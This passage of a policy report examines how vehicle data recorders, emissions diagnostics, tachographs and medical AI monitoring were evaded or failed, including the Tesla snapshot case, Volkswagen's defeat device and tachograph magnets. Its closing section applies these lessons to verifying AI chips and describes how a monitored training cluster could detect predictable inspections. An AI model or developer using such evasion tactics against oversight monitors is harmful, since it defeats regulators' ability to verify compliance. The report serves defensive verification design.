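- a minimum-risk manoeuvre, in which the car brings itself to a stop because the driver hasn't responded;
- a detected collision, or a severe failure of the system or the car.

Each entry has a date, a time to the second and, where relevant, a reason. A note in the regulation suggests enough storage for 2,500 timestamps, or about six months of use. The data must survive a serious crash, and investigators must be able to retrieve them even if the car has lost power.

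Suppose the system meets unexpected roadworks at 14:07:00 and asks the driver to take over. The driver doesn't respond, so at 14:07:10 the car starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre, and at 14:07:16 another car hits it. The log shows that the system was driving and gave the driver ten seconds' warning, but not how fast the car was going or whether its sensors had detected the other vehicle.

A separate crash recorder stores speed and braking data. The European Commission's *Event Data Recorder Implementation Plan* quotes the EU's legal definition, under which the device's only purpose is to store critical information from shortly before, during and immediately after a collision. The crash recorder therefore keeps no record of a near miss, while the automated-driving log covers every journey but in much less detail.

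Neither device has to store camera images, so even together they may not explain why a car failed to brake for a pedestrian. The UN originally intended recorders to help establish the cause of any crash, according to a framework quoted in *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* (Doherty, 2021). The working group later decided that the main purpose was to monitor safety and identify when the system was in control, with liability as a secondary use, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation. TRL, a British transport research organisation, still lists choosing the right data as a challenge, because the record should also explain near misses and emergency manoeuvres.

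The UN adopted broader rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety, and must continuously monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road, according to UN News (2026). The co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum in March that the drafts relied more on these duties and on the manufacturer's safety case than on pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs). This approach makes sense for software that changes after sale, but it makes regulators more dependent on what manufacturers report about themselves.

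The new rules set their own requirements for the automated-driving log, with detailed guidance in an annex. Sweden has asked whether the UN will align Regulation No. 157 with them, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Until it does, two cars with similar abilities could have different logs.

China's mandatory standard, GB 44497-2024, took effect in January 2026 and requires more data than Regulation No. 157. As well as timestamps for events such as takeover requests, it requires continuous data from the period around a collision or a serious risk of one. Investigators can then see what the car was doing in the seconds around a collision and some near misses.

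### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 100 kilometres per hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla, arguing that Autopilot was defective.

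The most important evidence was a file that Tesla calls a snapshot, which combines video with other data from the car's systems. Tesla can use it to make an augmented video showing what the car detected and planned to do. According to Electrek (2025), the car sent its snapshot to Tesla within about three minutes of the crash, then marked its own copy for deletion. IEEE Spectrum's *The Radical Scope of Tesla’s Data Hoard* describes this as the normal process, which frees space on the car's computer. As a result, Tesla had the only easily readable copy within minutes of the crash.

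Starting in May 2023, the plaintiffs asked Tesla for the crash data. Tesla searched its servers using the ID numbers for the car's computer and the trip. It found video from the front camera and some log data but no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one.

In August 2024, the plaintiffs got the car's two computers back from the Florida Highway Patrol. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker advising the plaintiffs strongly objected, because starting the computer could trigger updates that overwrote the evidence. The two sides eventually agreed on terms for him to access the data. That October, he found the deleted data within minutes of starting work on a forensic copy. He also found confirmation that Tesla's servers had received the snapshot.

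Tesla then admitted that it had had the file all along. The plaintiffs asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to rule against the company without a trial, arguing that it had deliberately hidden and tried to destroy evidence. She refused in the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). She found that Tesla had been negligent, but was not persuaded that it had withheld the data on purpose. She ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and analysing the snapshot. Electrek describes the same events as years of deception, and Thadani and Siddiqui report testimony from Tesla's Autopilot team that someone had probably acted to delete the server copy. The court's finding is the more reliable guide to what the plaintiffs had proved, but it doesn't rule out bad faith by someone at Tesla.

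Both sides used the recovered data. In the video shown to the jury, the car detected a vehicle about 52 metres away and a pedestrian at about 35 metres. The plaintiffs also said that radar logs would show the car had detected the SUV from more than 107 metres. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car needs about 78 metres to stop on a dry road, by the formula given earlier. A car that braked on the radar reading could therefore have stopped in time, while one that braked at 52 metres could only have slowed down. Tesla argued that the video showed McGee had time to react if he had been watching the road.

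In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $43 million in compensation from the company, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict does not mean that the jury found a cover-up. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) said the judge had ruled that its handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but had let the plaintiffs argue that this handling showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. Tesla also quoted one of the plaintiffs' experts, who told the press she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up.

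Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and on 9 November was still urging it to throw out the verdict, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026).

Whether Tesla was careless or dishonest matters little to anyone who has to rely on a manufacturer's records. Either way, the family went without the evidence for years, and the company that lost track of it had the most to lose in court. If Tesla is right that the snapshot helped its case, having Tesla keep the records didn't serve the company well either.

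The plaintiffs were also lucky that the deleted copy was still recoverable, that the police had kept the computers, and that the car had saved the confirmation from Tesla's server. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that he couldn't extract the data from a similar crash today because Tesla has tightened access. Better security protects drivers' data from thieves, but it also keeps out independent investigators unless they have a legal right of access.

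### Emissions diagnostics and the Volkswagen case

Cars sold in the United States since 1996 have had a standard diagnostic system that monitors the parts that control pollution. If a part deteriorates enough to push emissions past a set level, often 1.5 times the legal standard, the system stores a fault code and turns on a warning light. An inspector can plug in a reader and get the result in a few minutes.

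Some owners learned to erase fault codes just before an inspection. Regulators had anticipated this with readiness flags, which show whether the car has completed its self-tests since someone last cleared its memory. California later also required permanent fault codes, which a code reader can't erase and the car removes only after its own tests show that the fault is gone. Dishonest inspectors turned to "clean scanning", plugging the reader into a healthy car and recording the result as the faulty car's. Comparing the vehicle identification number in the scanned car's computer with the one on the paperwork catches much of this.

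None of these measures would have caught Volkswagen's emissions cheating. Regulators approved new cars by running them on rollers in a laboratory through a published pattern of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with a defeat device, software that used signals such as steering, speed and air pressure to recognise the test. The software ran the pollution controls properly during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

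Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road with portable equipment. In tests published in 2014, one Volkswagen's emissions were 15 to 35 times the limit. Volkswagen offered technical explanations for more than a year. It admitted to the software in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

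The diagnostics hadn't revealed the cheating because no part was broken. Volkswagen controlled both the engine software and the diagnostics, and the engine was doing what the company had programmed it to do. Attestation wouldn't have helped either, because the defeat device was part of the official software. Finding it requires someone to examine what the approved program does. Contag and colleagues (2017) later showed this was possible when they searched about 900 versions of engine firmware and found a potential defeat device in more than 400.

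Owners have cheated on a large scale too. In 2020, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that owners had removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks, roughly 15% of the trucks in the classes it studied, over about a decade. They wanted more power, better fuel economy or to avoid expensive repairs. Companies sold them software that switched off the controls and stopped the diagnostics from reporting faults. This is one of the better estimates of how many owners will disable a built-in monitor when doing so is easy and inspections are rare.

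Euro 7, the EU's latest emissions law (Regulation (EU) 2024/1257), is meant to measure pollution more directly. New types of car and van need on-board monitoring from 29 November 2026, and all new cars and vans a year later. The system has to track exhaust emissions while the car is in use, detect when they are too high, warn the driver and make the data available outside the car. It could catch a car that pollutes heavily even though every part passes its own test. But the carmaker still supplies the sensors and the software that interprets them, so regulators will still need to test cars on the road with their own equipment. The requirement is only days old, so there is no record yet of how well it works.

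### Tachographs and the magnet

A tachograph records how long a lorry or coach driver drives and rests. EU rules generally limit driving to nine hours a day and require a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving. New vehicles covered by the rules have had digital tachographs since 2006. Drivers, employers, workshops and police each have their own type of smart card, which determines what they can read or change. Unlike a carmaker's crash data, the record is therefore available to several parties with different interests.

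The cheapest attack used a strong magnet to create false readings without altering the digital record. The magnet disrupted the gearbox sensor that signals to the tachograph that the wheels are turning. The tachograph could then record the driver as resting while the lorry travelled at 80 kilometres per hour, even though the cryptography worked perfectly.

The EU responded by requiring a second, independent source of motion data in new equipment from 2012. If the gearbox sensor shows the lorry parked while the other source shows it moving, the tachograph records a conflict. Some cheats then turned to altered sensors and hidden switches, which are harder to find than a magnet and usually need a specialist to install.

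The next generation, the smart tachograph, arrived in 2019. It records the lorry's satellite position at the start and end of the day and after every three hours of driving. It also has a short-range radio that lets police check a passing lorry for warning signs, such as a sensor fault, a motion conflict or a recent break in the power supply. Police use this signal to decide which lorries to stop and examine. They can't legally issue a fine based on the signal alone.

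Roadside checks are a poor measure of how common tampering is. Police prefer to stop lorries that look suspicious, so the share of manipulated tachographs they find is probably higher than the share on the road, but they also miss well-hidden devices. The radio makes comparisons over time harder too, because if it helps police choose which lorries to stop, the detection rate will rise even if no more drivers are cheating. A reliable figure would need thorough inspections of lorries chosen at random.

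### Medical AI after approval

Medical AI has no equivalent of the tachograph. A device may log its software version, faults and use, but it rarely receives data showing whether its diagnoses were right. Most performance monitoring therefore takes place outside the device, in hospitals, at the manufacturer or in shared databases. The American College of Radiology, for example, runs a registry that compares the output of AI tools with radiologists' reports.

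Wong and colleagues (2021) independently tested a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on records from about 38,000 hospital stays. The tool was developed by Epic, which sells hospital record systems. At the alert level the researchers chose, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Nothing built into the tool had revealed how many cases it was missing. The tool had not gone through FDA review, so the result doesn't show how well approved devices work.

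Public evidence on approved devices comes mainly from recalls and incident reports. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2025) examined 950 FDA-authorised AI devices and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was errors in diagnosis or measurement. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) matched 823 AI devices to 943 incident reports, nearly all of which concerned a few products.

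The lack of reports about the other devices does not show that they were working well. The reporting system is designed for malfunctions and injuries, which people notice. A tumour detector that gradually misses more tumours may never produce a recognisable incident. The manufacturer has little commercial reason to look for the decline, and the hospital may not have the staff to do so. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in use, which suggests that the field had no settled method.

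### Which lessons apply to AI chips

The tachograph's second motion source is probably the easiest remedy to copy. For a chip, the equivalent is the verifier's own power meter.

The Tesla case is a good argument for sending evidence to a second party immediately. If the Model S had sent a regulator even a 32-byte hash of its snapshot on the night of the crash, the regulator would have known that the file existed, and investigators could have checked any later copy against the hash. Chips could likewise send the daily log hash described earlier to an outside auditor as well as the manufacturer. The auditor would also need a legal right to demand the readings themselves, because they can't be recovered from the hash if their owner loses the file.

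Volkswagen's software could detect an emissions test because the test was predictable. A monitored cluster could do the same if inspectors always ran the same benchmark or announced their visits, so a verifier should take measurements at random times during ordinary work. Independent researchers could expose Volkswagen's cheating by renting or borrowing a car and measuring its exhaust on the road, but they can't test an AI developer's training cluster this way unless a law or treaty gives them access.

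Physical inspection is otherwise easier for chips than for lorries. Europe's millions of lorries are spread across a continent, whereas a single site can hold 100,000 GPUs. A team could check a random sample of 300 GPUs in one visit and return later to check the same ones for changes. This advantage applies only to declared chips.

The adversaries also have very different resources. A driver with a magnet wants a few more hours on the road, and a pickup owner wants a more powerful engine. Neither will spend millions of dollars to defeat a monitor, yet many have succeeded. A government or a large AI company could spend that much on a single attack. A redesigned tachograph that worked against lorry drivers is therefore only weak evidence that similar protection would work on a chip. The failures are quite strong evidence that a weaker design wouldn't.

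Vehicle regulators also have more time to correct a failure than AI regulators would. Volkswagen cheated in the United States for about six years before regulators forced an admission, and they could still order it to repair or buy back the cars. Nobody could recall model weights that a developer had already copied elsewhere. Vehicle regulators have often been able to learn from a scandal and redesign the equipment for the next generation, but a monitor enforcing a limit on AI training would have to work the first time someone seriously tried to evade it.
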